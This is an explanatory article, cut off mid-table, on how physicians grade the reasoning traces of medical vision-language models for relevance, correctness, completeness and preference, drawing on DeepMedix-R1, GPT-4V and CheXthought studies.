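# How physicians grade the reasoning of medical vision-language models: relevance, correctness, completeness and preference

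## What a reasoning trace is and why physicians grade it

A medical vision-language model is an AI system that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of a rash, along with some text, and produces text. Developers build these models mainly for two tasks. In visual question answering, a user asks something about the image, such as whether there is fluid around the lungs, and the model answers, sometimes by choosing from a list of options. In report generation, the model drafts the report that a radiologist (a physician who specialises in reading medical images) would otherwise write. The report has a "findings" section that describes the image and an "impression" section that picks out what matters for the patient.

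Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or trace. The practice grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, which *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) describes as getting a language model to break a problem into intermediate steps instead of answering directly. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. A step is one numbered or separated unit of a trace, usually a single observation ("the heart is of normal size") or inference ("so heart failure is unlikely").

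Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*, print several traces from their chest X-ray model, DeepMedix-R1. The last of four steps in one of them reads, in shortened form:

> The bony thorax … specifically in [30, 50, 480, 500], appears intact without any fractures …

The bony thorax here means the ribs, the collarbones and the visible part of the spine. The four numbers mark a box on a 512-by-512-pixel image, running from 30 to 480 pixels across and from 50 to 500 pixels down. The box ties the statement to a region of the image, so that a reader can check it there. Researchers call this grounding. This box covers more than three quarters of the image, so it narrows the search very little. The step also contradicts the radiologist's report on the same image, which lists several old fractures of the right ribs. The model's final answer does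 not mention the bones. Anyone who compared only that answer with the report would have noticed that a finding was missing, but not that the model had stated the opposite in its reasoning.

### Why accuracy on final answers is not enough

Developers usually measure a model by its accuracy, the share of its final answers that match a reference answer the researchers treat as correct. For chest X-rays, the reference answer often comes from the report a radiologist wrote at the time. That report is one reader's opinion and may be wrong, as Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own data in *CheXthought*.

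Even with a perfect reference answer, accuracy measures only a model's conclusion. Sim and Chen distinguish this outcome from "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic that leads to it. *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If a user asks which region of an X-ray looks abnormal, a model might answer "cardiac region" and add that the heart appears enlarged. To establish this properly, a reader finds the outlines of the heart and the chest, measures the greatest width of each, and checks whether the heart takes up more than half the width of the chest. A model could give the same correct answer without doing any of this.

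A model can often guess the right answer to a question about an image without seeing it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked a language model yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays without giving it the images. It scored 91.8% on one block of 452 questions in which every finding was present, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. On 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix of yes and no answers, the same model scored 46.4%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, across ten domains, 46% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. Some of those correct answers must be luck, because five models had a chance to guess each one.

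A model without the image may still write as though it had one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from standard test questions and found that four leading models of the time kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy, while their traces described images they had not been given. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that when the heart tracing in a question about a heart attack was replaced with a blank placeholder, several models invented features of the tracing that fitted one or another of the answer options. Even when such an answer is correct, it rests on a finding that is not in the image. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that five of six leading models invented abnormalities even when given a real, normal chest X-ray.

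A model can also reach a wrong answer through reasonable steps. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' responses to one breast-screening exam. Radiologists classify such exams on a standard scale called BI-RADS, on which 0 means that the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging, and 1 means that nothing is abnormal. The reference answer was 0. InternVL3 answered 0 and was marked correct, although its explanation described a normal breast, which would call for a 1. MedGemma also described the breast as normal, but answered 1 and was marked wrong. Nam and colleagues call MedGemma's reasoning the sound one. Its inference was sound, but the observation it started from was presumably mistaken, given the reference answer. To record both, a grader needs to judge the observation and the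 inference separately.

Nam and colleagues sorted responses by whether the answer and the explanation each pointed to the correct category. A wrong answer with a right explanation made up less than 5% of responses for every model and task. This is weak evidence that such mismatches are rare, because a text-matching program did the sorting and counted an explanation as right if it supported the right category. Even InternVL3's self-contradictory response was counted as right on both parts. The prompt also asked for the answer first and one sentence of explanation at the end, which made mismatches less likely than they would be with longer reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which used questions without images, reports one case of a wrong answer after partly correct reasoning and another of a right answer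 after flawed reasoning.

Experts who read the reasoning find many errors in it. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported flawed rationales behind 35.5% of the correct answers of GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model reached 95% diagnostic accuracy while about 68% of its traces contained clinically incorrect steps. If both figures cover the same cases, at least 63% of cases had a correct diagnosis and a flawed trace. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the arthritis study counts a trace as flawed if it contains even one incorrect step, and a longer trace has more chances to contain one.

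### What raters grade, and with what labels

A rater is a person who assigns labels to a model's output. The rib example shows why physicians are used as raters. A program can compare an answer with a report, but deciding whether a statement is true of the image takes someone who can read the image. *CARE* (2026) fell short of that standard because it could reach only people with "PhD/MD-level knowledge", and it names experts with clinical experience as a goal for later work.

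Raters can grade a single step, a whole trace, or a pair of traces that two models wrote about the same image, and the choice changes what a result means. If one step in a five-step trace is false, a rater who labels steps records four passes and one failure. A rater who gives the whole trace one true-or-false label, as the raters for *CARE* did, has to decide whether one false step makes the whole trace false. The *CARE* raters saw 35 cases, all of which the model had answered correctly, so their labels help estimate how often a right answer comes with an acceptable trace but don't cover the traces behind wrong answers.

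The label may be a yes or no, a point on a graded scale, or a choice between two traces. Yes-or-no labels are quick to give and easy to count, but they don't distinguish a harmless slip from a dangerous error, which a graded scale can do. Sharma and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, and *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), a study of brain imaging and depression, used one from 1 to 4 in half-point increments. With a scale, however, raters have to agree on what a 3 means. Choosing between two traces avoids that difficulty because the rater only has to say which is better, but the preferred trace may still be a bad one.

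Blinding means withholding information that might sway a rater. Researchers use the word both for hiding who wrote the trace and for hiding the correct diagnosis. Sharma and colleagues hid authorship when they compared traces by radiologists with traces by three models. They had the models use the same structured format as the radiologists, removed all identifying information, shuffled the order, and changed the anonymous labels from case to case so that raters could not learn which label belonged to which author. For *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), a radiologist graded a model's reasoning on 20 breast-imaging cases without knowing the tissue diagnosis.

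The diagnosis can't always be hidden from the rater. To judge whether a step bears on the correct answer, the rater has to know that answer, so the annotation form of Zhu and colleagues shows it above the traces. A rater who knows the answer will catch more errors, but might also grade more generously when a trace reaches the correct diagnosis.

### Four positions

Researchers who agree that accuracy is not enough disagree about what else to measure. One position is that physicians should apply separate criteria at each level. They judge each step for relevance (whether it bears on the correct answer) and correctness (whether it is true of the image and of medicine), each whole trace for completeness (whether it contains everything needed to reach the correct answer), and each pair of traces by preference. The DeepMedix-R1 study works this way. The argument for this is that a step can have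 one of these qualities and lack another. The step about the ribs was relevant, since the radiologist's report mentions rib fractures, but it was false, and a single mark would not show which of the two criteria it failed. The scheme is laborious, though, because two traces of five steps each require 20 labels for steps and two for completeness, plus the preferences.

Others would have physicians rate the trace as a whole, on graded scales for several qualities. Sharma and colleagues used four: how comprehensively the trace covers the findings, whether its conclusions follow from its observations, whether its statements are factual, and whether it locates findings correctly. The argument for rating the whole trace is that reasoning consists largely of connections between statements. One of their examples of the lowest score is a trace in which "No effusion" leads to "Suspected effusion" (an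 effusion is a build-up of fluid). Either statement might be judged correct on its own, depending on the image, but the two contradict each other, and a rater who grades one step at a time has no obvious place to record that.

Automatic grading is meant to save experts' time. Zhou and colleagues found that expert evaluation of their 500 questions took about 62 hours on average, while a language model took about 52 minutes to grade the same material against reasoning that experts had written beforehand. Such a grader is called an LLM judge, and the expert reasoning is called a reference trace. *OpenMedReason* (2026) uses a checklist for the same purpose, with items on what the image shows, general medical facts, and the inferences that link the evidence to the answer. A new trace is scored on whether it addresses each item and whether it gets the item right. Physicians still write or approve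 the references, and their own grades are used to test whether the judge can be trusted. It is still unclear how fair it is to grade a trace against a fixed reference when the trace reaches the right answer through reasoning the reference's writers did not think of.

The last position is that any of these grades may not show whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. A trace can be true, complete and persuasive without being faithful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes models that made claims about the image but gave the same answer whatever image they received. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, a clinical psychologist gave higher marks to traces a model wrote when its prompt included fuller imaging information, but the researchers warn that this does not show the model used the information faithfully.

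Supporters of separate criteria and supporters of whole-trace scales disagree about whether faults in reasoning lie in single statements or in the links between them, and about how much information a yes-or-no label loses. An LLM judge could in principle apply either scheme. Supporters of automatic grading disagree with both groups about whether physicians should read each new trace or write references once and check the judge. The doubt about faithfulness is separate, because someone could accept every label the physicians gave and still deny that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. This may hardly matter to a physician who uses the trace as a list of claims to check against the image, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that takes well-graded traces as a reason to trust the model's next answer, since a physician may never read the trace for that answer.

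## The case for separate criteria at the level of step, trace and model pair

Suppose a physician gives the same low mark to three traces about possible fluid around the lungs. The first spends most of its steps on the shoulders. The second describes the relevant part of the image but reports fluid that isn't there. The third correctly states that the left side is clear but never mentions the right side. These problems need different fixes, but a developer who sees only the marks can't tell them apart. A model that produces irrelevant steps needs training or prompting that keeps it to the question. A model that misreads the image has to get better at reading images, and a longer trace may only add steps that build on the mistake. A model that stops too early needs a longer trace.

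The faults also affect a reader differently. A physician can skip an irrelevant step, and if she notices that the trace left out the right lung, she can look at it herself. A false step is harder to deal with because it looks like the true ones, so she has to check every step. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models, adds that when people use traces for debugging or teaching, one wrong step can do damage even if the final answer is correct.

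### Evidence that the faults come apart

Researchers labelled these faults separately before there were medical reasoning models. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked paid workers to mark three kinds of error in a model's answers to general-knowledge questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; false or unverifiable sentences; and information missing from the answer as a whole. They trained a separate scoring model for each kind of error, then used the three scores to train the answering model. It made fewer errors of every kind than a model trained on the same workers' overall preferences. When they left out the completeness score, the answers stayed factual but became incomplete, as one would expect if the faults are separate.

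The finer labels took longer per answer. In about six minutes per question, a worker either marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers with one another.

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best medical evidence that different faults need different repairs. Its questions come from radiology teaching cases with more than six images each on average. A language model split each explanation into small steps, and two medical experts graded 202 steps from 50 cases. Of the 44 steps with errors, 77% involved misreading the images and 23% involved flawed reasoning. If misreading is the main problem, better information about the images should help much more than extra writing by the model, and it did. When the researchers gave four models radiologists' imaging summaries of the cases, accuracy rose by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points. When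 the models first wrote their own descriptions or summaries, accuracy fell every time.

The first result probably overstates the point, because the radiologists presumably knew the diagnosis when they wrote their summaries and may have picked out what supported it. That doesn't explain the second result, which a single quality score would have given no reason to expect.

Outside medicine, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the many criteria applied to reasoning traces and sorted them into four. Groundedness is whether a step is true to the information given. Validity is whether it is free of errors, and in particular whether it follows from earlier steps. Coherence is whether earlier steps supply what the step relies on, and utility is whether the step helps to reach the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier argue that these criteria are independent,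 since a valid step may be useless and an invalid one may precede a right answer. On one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, 51.8% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. Similarly, automatic graders trained to predict whether a step leads to the right answer were markedly worse at spotting invalid steps than graders trained to spot them.

The DeepMedix-R1 study uses "relevance" in a sense close to utility. Correctness covers groundedness and part of validity, because a single step may contain both an observation and an inference. None of the study's step labels corresponds to coherence.

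A label of "false" covers both a misread image and an error in medical knowledge, which need different fixes, so Yao and colleagues also recorded the type of each error. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of errors in traces, which radiologists and cognitive psychologists adapted from the categories radiology already uses for human readers' errors.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how much an error matters. Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each step was critical to the diagnosis, and only 182 of the 1,509 erroneous steps it found were critical. A plain correctness score counts all 1,509 equally. There is therefore a case for more separate criteria than any study is likely to collect, and how many to use depends largely on how much of physicians' time the researchers can get.

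### How the DeepMedix-R1 study collected its labels

The DeepMedix-R1 study exists in two versions. The first, *A Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation with Grounded Reasoning* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), already contains the physicians' annotation. The trace about the ribs comes from the revised version, by Zhu and colleagues.

The researchers drew 210 cases at random from XrayBench, a test collection they had built from existing datasets. About 68% of the items in its first version were questions about an image, and the rest asked for a section of a report. A random sample should have a similar mix, but the published results do not separate the two tasks.

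For each case, DeepMedix-R1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, each wrote a trace. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason before answering, and say they chose it because the other medical models could not produce reasoning for their answers. DeepMedix-R1 is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the comparison can show what the extra training changed, but not how DeepMedix-R1 would fare against a strong reasoning model.

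Four physicians with expertise in chest X-rays graded the reasoning in two groups, and each group covered all 210 cases. They labelled each step for relevance and correctness, and each trace for completeness. Under the paper's criteria, a correct step must reflect the X-ray truly, "including specific local regions", and a complete trace must contain enough description to reach the correct answer. The physicians also stated two preferences for each model pair. The grounded preference was for the model that described the image better in detail, taking into account whether it gave detailed descriptions at all, whether they were correct, and how they related to the correct answer. The overall preference was for the model whose reasoning was more professional and went further towards the correct answer.

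Every step receives one label for relevance and another for correctness, so a step that is both irrelevant and false fails twice. Wu and colleagues avoided this by having workers check a phrase for truth only if they had not already marked it as irrelevant. Using both labels describes each step more fully, but the two scores can then count the same step, and adding them would penalise that step twice.

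The revised version includes the form that the physicians filled in. It shows the task, the reference answer and the first model's final answer, followed by a table with one row for each step and columns for relevance and correctness. The physician enters 1 or 0 in each cell, then does the same below the table for whether the reasoning is complete. The form repeats the final answer, table and completeness entry for the second model. If traces had four steps on average, each group would have needed to supply about 4,200 labels: 3,360 for steps, 420 for completeness and 420 for preference.

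Physicians need the reference answer to judge relevance, but seeing it can make their judgments of correctness less reliable. A tired rater with hundreds of steps left may compare the step with the reference and hardly look at the X-ray. The label then measures agreement with the reference and carries over any mistakes in it. The form also shows each model's final answer, so the rater knows whether the model got the case right before judging its reasoning.

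The form calls the models "model 1" and "model 2", but the paper doesn't say whether the physicians knew which was which, or whether the order changed from case to case. Even without names, DeepMedix-R1 might have been easy to recognise, because its steps tend to end with "specifically in" and a set of coordinates. The paper also doesn't say how the two physicians in a group arrived at one set of labels. They may have discussed each case, labelled separately and averaged, or divided the cases between them. If they divided the cases, each group's results would be those of two individuals working on different X-rays.

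The rule for ties is also missing. The two models' preference shares always add up to 1, so ties were not a third category. If each group had made one choice for each of the 210 cases, every share would correspond to a whole number of cases. Group 1's shares do, with Qwen preferred overall in 55 cases. But Group 2's share for Qwen, 0.2548, corresponds to 53.5 cases. Either the group split ties, or it averaged two physicians' choices, or some cases dropped out.

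### What the physicians found

The table gives the share of positive labels for the first three criteria and the share of cases won for the two preferences.

| Criterion | DeepMedix-R1: group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.932 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| Correctness | 0.701 | 0.799 | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
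| Completeness | 0.765 | 0.954 | 0.859 | 0.622 | 0.924 | 0.773 |
| Grounded preference | 0.810 | 0.732 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.268 | 0.229 |
| Overall preference | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.742 | 0.262 | 0.255 | 0.258 |

On average the two models are level on relevance and correctness. DeepMedix-R1 is ahead on completeness by almost nine points, and it wins about three quarters of the comparisons on both kinds of preference. Someone who had collected only preferences would have concluded that its reasoning was far better. The step labels add that about a quarter of its steps were false, and that this was no improvement on the model it came from. (Its training rewarded it for writing coordinates, which may have helped it with grounded preference.)

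The two groups disagreed about correctness. Group 1 found Qwen's steps correct more often, by six points, while group 2 found DeepMedix-R1's steps correct more often, by about five and a half. These opposite findings nearly cancel out in the average, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the models are equally accurate.

Group 1's labels also provide the study's best example of why separate criteria might be useful. Group 1 judged Qwen's steps correct more often, but judged its traces complete less often, by 14 points. A single mark for general quality would have combined these two differences.

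In their discussion, Lin and colleagues call DeepMedix-R1's scores for correctness and completeness "significantly higher" than Qwen's, but their table does not fully support this. DeepMedix-R1's average is slightly lower for correctness and higher for completeness, and the table does not include a statistical test. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of traces as independent samples puts the difference in completeness at about three standard errors for group 1, which would be hard to attribute to chance, and little more than one for group 2. The researchers' other conclusion, that neither score is good enough for clinical use, is sounder.

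### Grading one trace

One of the published traces is for a patient with an endotracheal tube, which carries air into the windpipe, and a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach. The model had to write the findings section of the radiology report. The writer, not the physicians, assigned the labels below as an illustration, using the radiologist's printed report without the X-ray. Under the strict rule used here, a step is incorrect if any of its claims conflicts with the radiologist's report.

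| Step, in short | Reference report | Relevant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The endotracheal tube ends just above the carina and is correctly placed | It ends at least 5.2 cm above the carina | 1 | 0 |
| 2. The nasogastric tube passes below the diaphragm; its tip is out of view | It follows the expected course; the tip is not visible | 1 | 1 |
| 3. There are effusions on both sides | There is no large effusion | 1 | 0 |
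| 4. Opacities at both lung bases suggest atelectasis | New opacities in both lower lobes suggest pneumonia | 1 | 0 |
| 5. The heart and mediastinum are normal | The heart is unchanged | 1 | 1 |

The carina is the point where the windpipe divides. Physicians care about the tube's distance from the carina because a tube that slips past it may supply air to only one lung. Step 1 is right that the tube is present, and may be right that its position is acceptable, since the report mentions no problem with it. But the distance given as the reason is wrong by several centimetres.

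The label for step 3 is the most doubtful. "No large effusion" doesn't rule out small ones, and the step doesn't give a size. But it describes fluid "layering along the lateral chest walls", which sounds like more than a small amount. A physician could quickly settle this by looking at the X-ray.

In step 4 the observation is right, but the interpretation differs from the radiologist's. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, so it usually reduces lung volume. The radiologist notes that the opacities (pale areas) are new although the lung volumes have not changed, and takes this as a reason to suspect pneumonia.

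Step 5 passes because nothing in the report plainly contradicts it, but "unchanged" does not mean "normal", since an enlarged heart can stay the same size. The report also mentions an enlarged vein in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. The form has no "can't tell" option.

So the trace scores five out of five for relevance and two out of five for correctness. It also fails on completeness, because it omits pneumonia, the most urgent concern in the report, as well as the low lung volumes, the enlarged blood vessels and the changes in both shoulders. The model could hardly have avoided some of these omissions, because the radiologist was comparing the X-ray with an earlier one. A model that sees only the current image cannot determine whether a finding is "new" or "bigger than before", so on a literal reading of the definition, no such model could write a complete trace for this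 report.

The step labels also miss a contradiction between a step and the final answer. Step 2 correctly describes the tip of the nasogastric tube as out of view, but the model's final answer places it in the upper part of the stomach.

The paper does not include Qwen's trace for this X-ray, so the example can't illustrate the two preferences. A developer could still learn from the labels that the other model's trace covers suitable topics, misjudges several of them, and omits the finding that most needed action.

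### Where the definitions strain

Relevance is hardest to judge for true negative findings. In another published case, DeepMedix-R1 is asked for all the tubes, lines and anatomical findings present, and the reference answer lists four: atelectasis, a line in the internal jugular vein, lung opacity and pleural effusion. Two of the five steps in the model's trace are negative findings: the heart is not enlarged, and there is no pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The reference answer doesn't depend on either, so a literal-minded rater would fail both. A radiologist might pass them, because ruling out a pneumothorax is part of reading any chest X-ray properly. If the other three steps pass, relevance is 0.6 for the first rater and 1.0 for the second.

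Lee and Hockenmaier describe two precise definitions of utility that researchers have used, and either could serve here. A step may count as useful if it belongs to a known correct solution, or if it raises the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point on. The first definition would probably exclude the pneumothorax step, while the second might include it but would require a physician to guess the probabilities.

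A false step can be a problem for relevance too. For one question, whether there is a lesion in the left lung, the reference answer is yes. DeepMedix-R1's trace covers the left lung region by region, reports no findings and concludes that there is no lesion. Every step is on the subject, but the trace leads away from the correct answer. Both models scored 0.960 on relevance, so the physicians must usually have accepted steps that were merely on the subject. That is a reasonable reading of the definition, but it makes the criterion so easy to satisfy that it did not distinguish these two models.

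Researchers need a rule for grading steps that are only partly right. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a step as an error if at least one of its factual claims is incorrect or lacks support in established knowledge. The illustration above used a similar rule. Under a more forgiving rule, which passes a step if its main observation is true, steps 1 and 4 would also pass, and the trace would score four out of five instead of two. The definition that Lin and colleagues gave their physicians doesn't specify which rule to use. A correctness of 0.750 could therefore mean that a quarter of the steps contained some slip or, considerably worse, that a quarter were wrong about their main point.

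Grading each step separately can also make one misreading look like two. Asked whether a patient's aorta is tortuous (abnormally winding), DeepMedix-R1 wrote in its first step that the contour looked irregular, and wrote much the same in its second step about the same box. The reference answer is no. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* would count both steps as errors, because it judges each step independently and counts a false claim again when a later step repeats it. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, includes a penalty that depends on where the first critical error occurs. That seems closer to what a teacher would want to know, though finding the first critical error takes more judgement than labelling each step in turn.

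Another difficulty is that a trace's box can contradict its text. Radiologists conventionally view a frontal chest X-ray as if the patient were facing them, so the patient's left lung appears on the right of the image. The trace about the lung lesion states this correctly, but its box covers the left half of the image. In a different case, the reference answer places the pleural effusion on the right side. The trace's text does too, but its box is on the right of the image, which is the patient's left.

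These steps should fail by the paper's definition, because correctness includes "specific local regions". But a rater who reads the words and skims the coordinates would pass the second one. The printed form has a row for the text of each step, and nothing in it indicates that the physicians saw the boxes drawn on the X-ray. Locating a box by eye from four coordinates on an image 512 pixels wide is slow, so they may not always have done it. The paper also states no tolerance for a box that is slightly off, or for one so large that it could hardly miss the finding. The logic of separate criteria implies that the box should have its own label, because a model that finds the effusion but misplaces the box needs a different fix from one that doesn't find the effusion.

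Whether a trace is complete depends on what "sufficient" means. In one case, the question is whether there is pleural thickening, and the reference answer is yes. DeepMedix-R1's trace covers both lower corners of the lungs, the edges of the lungs, the area around the heart and the upper zones, and concludes that there is no evidence of thickening. The final answer is nevertheless "yes". This trace passes if completeness means covering every area it should, but fails if it means that the correct answer follows from the trace, because the opposite answer follows.

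In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, annotators compared each trace with a list of standard steps and gave it 7 × (*M*/*N*) points, where *N* is the number of standard steps and *M* is the number that the trace covered. Under this scoring rule, a step did not count as covered if it contained an error.

The DeepMedix-R1 physicians can't have consistently followed the rule that one false step makes a trace incomplete. If they had, every complete trace would contain only correct steps, and if traces are of similar length, the share of complete traces could not exceed the share of correct steps. In group 2, DeepMedix-R1 scored 0.954 for completeness and 0.799 for correctness, so that group must have labelled at least 15% of the model's traces complete although they contained a false step. The group seems to have used completeness to mean coverage. Coverage is worth measuring, but the definition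 requires more, and anyone who reads the score of 0.859 as the share of traces from which the correct answer can be derived will overestimate the model.

### Cutting a trace into steps

All the step scores depend on what counts as one step. The five steps of the trace about the two tubes contain roughly ten claims, counting the two sides of the effusion separately and leaving out the remark about correct placement. Six of the claims agree with the report or at least don't conflict with it. The trace scores 0.6 when graded by claim, 0.4 when graded by step under the strict rule, and 0 when graded as a single unit, even though the physician's opinion of the X-ray is the same each time.

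*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses a made-up sentence to show that the share of true claims can depend on how a sentence is split: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If the sentence is split into two claims, that he was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic, both are false. If it is split into four, that he was a mathematician, a philosopher, a food critic and French, half are true.

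They also measured the effect on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. They split the same biographies into claims by several methods and scored the claims with a standard measure of factual accuracy. The scores changed with the method. One method produced 20 claims per biography that the original text supported, and another produced 42.

Splitting reasoning into the smallest possible claims has drawbacks. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of automatic fact-checking, notes that very small claims lose the context that makes them checkable, so neither very large nor very small claims are ideal. A rater can't grade "The tip is out of view" without knowing which tube it refers to. Splitting this finely also separates an observation from the conclusion drawn from it, and then nobody grades the inference between them.

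According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of studies divide a reasoning trace into steps at every blank line. A language model can instead divide the trace by meaning, but it may place the boundaries differently each time and may even change the wording, so that the rater grades text the original model did not write. Splitting at blank lines avoids these problems, but it depends on layout habits, which Lee and Hockenmaier attribute to a model's training material and which may differ considerably between two models. They also note that newer models often propose an idea, reject it and try another. A rater who grades each step separately will mark the rejected idea as false, although rejecting it may have been the best reasoning in the trace.

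Differences in step length can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose each of a model's claims is independently true with probability *p*, and a step passes only if all its *k* claims are true. The chance that a step passes is then *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If two models both score 0.75, the claim accuracy is 75% for a model that makes one claim per step and about 87% for a model that makes two. Real errors aren't independent, so the true gap would be smaller, but in the same direction.

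DeepMedix-R1 was trained on examples with numbered steps, so its traces are already divided into steps. Lin and colleagues do not say how they divided Qwen's traces, or how long either model's steps were. If one model's steps contained more claims than the other's, the two models could differ in accuracy despite their almost identical correctness scores, and readers could not tell from the published figures which was more accurate.

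## The case for rating the whole trace on graded scales

The main argument for rating a trace as a whole is that reasoning is, as Sim and Chen put it, a flow of logic, so a physician has to read the statements together to judge it. The physician also doesn't have to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4V a case in which the patient's pupils narrowed to focus on a near object but not in response to light. GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, which produces the same sign and has a very different cause. Every sentence in such a trace could be true, and a form with one row per step has nowhere to record the missing argument. A yes-or-no label for completeness could record the omission, but not how much it weakens the conclusion. A rater who reads the whole trace can also give a model credit for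 considering an idea and rejecting it.

Graded scales keep differences that a yes-or-no label discards. Suppose an X-ray shows ten findings. A trace that covers eight and a trace that covers two are both incomplete, but on the comprehensiveness scale of Sharma and colleagues the first would get a 4 and the second a 1. If a developer improved a model from two findings to eight, the mean score would rise, while the share of complete traces would stay at zero. Grades are also quicker to record. Rating a pair of traces on four scales takes only eight grades, far fewer than the labels that the DeepMedix-R1 scheme requires.

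Whole-trace scales also let researchers compare models with physicians, whose reasoning doesn't come in numbered steps. Medical educators were already grading doctors in training this way, using scales such as Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), a 10-point scale for clinical reasoning. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) describes its four parts as the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading one and the justification for the alternatives. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (2025), clinicians used two of these parts to rate residents' admission notes. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* (2024) reports median R-IDEA scores of 7.0 for residents, 7.5 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for a specially trained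 version of GPT-4. None of the four parts measures whether a statement about an image is true, so a study of vision-language models needs further scales for that.

In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) also had doctors judge whole texts on several qualities. The doctors compared responses from medical language models for factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, without knowing which model had written them. But they chose between responses instead of grading them, and the tasks, such as summarising clinical notes, involved only text. The company John Snow Labs developed the method, and its own small model beat GPT-4o in the comparison.

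### GPT-4V: three sections, three grades

Jin and colleagues made an early attempt to grade reasoning about images. They took 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and prompted GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer, each in a separate section. Nine physicians from different specialties graded the sections as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each question went to one physician, who had the journal's answer and explanation and had to give a reason for any grade below correct.

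GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, and the physicians answered 77.8% correctly without looking anything up, a difference that could be due to chance. Of GPT-4V's correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one section, and some had flaws in more than one. The image description was flawed in 27.2%, the recalled knowledge in 8.9% and the reasoning in 12.4%. OpenAI has long since superseded GPT-4V, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. The design is still instructive because grading each section separately showed that the main weakness was misreading the image, the same weakness Yao and colleagues later found in newer models.

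The study also shows how easily researchers can lose the distinctions a graded scale records. The grade "partially correct" covered image descriptions that missed minor details with little effect on the interpretation. The researchers appear to count both lower grades as flawed. If so, a missed minor detail counts as much toward the 35.5% as an invented abnormality.

The definition of the lowest reasoning grade is also a problem. It describes severely flawed reasoning "leading to an incorrect conclusion", so, read literally, no trace that ends in the right answer can receive it, however bad the reasoning. This effectively left only two of the three grades for traces with correct answers, which the study set out to examine.

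The choice of grader may also have affected the results. Across specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Jin and colleagues suggest that spotting flawed reasoning may take the same ability as answering the question. If so, a physician might report few flaws either because the model reasoned well or because the physician missed some. But each specialty had only one physician in the main analysis, so the differences in flaws found may instead be due to GPT-4V reasoning worse in some specialties than in others.

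### Radiologists and models on the same scales

For *CheXthought*, Sharma and colleagues asked radiologists to talk through an X-ray while dragging a cursor over the areas they were looking at, and a program transcribed their speech into traces. For the blinded comparison, the researchers chose 300 X-rays from different patients, half of them normal, and gave the same images to three models: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google. Three attending (fully qualified) radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset graded all 1,200 human and model traces on four scales. Each radiologist gave 4,800 grades, not many more than the roughly 4,200 labels that each group in the DeepMedix-R1 study would have needed for 420 traces.

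The rubric defines every grade:

| Scale | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness: share of findings identified | Over 90%, no meaningful errors | 75–90%, minor error | 50–74% | 25–49%, key findings missed | Under 25%, major errors |
| Causal support: whether the reasoning supports the final findings | Fully, with explicit evidence | Nearly all supported | Mostly, but vaguely | Partly | Unsupported |
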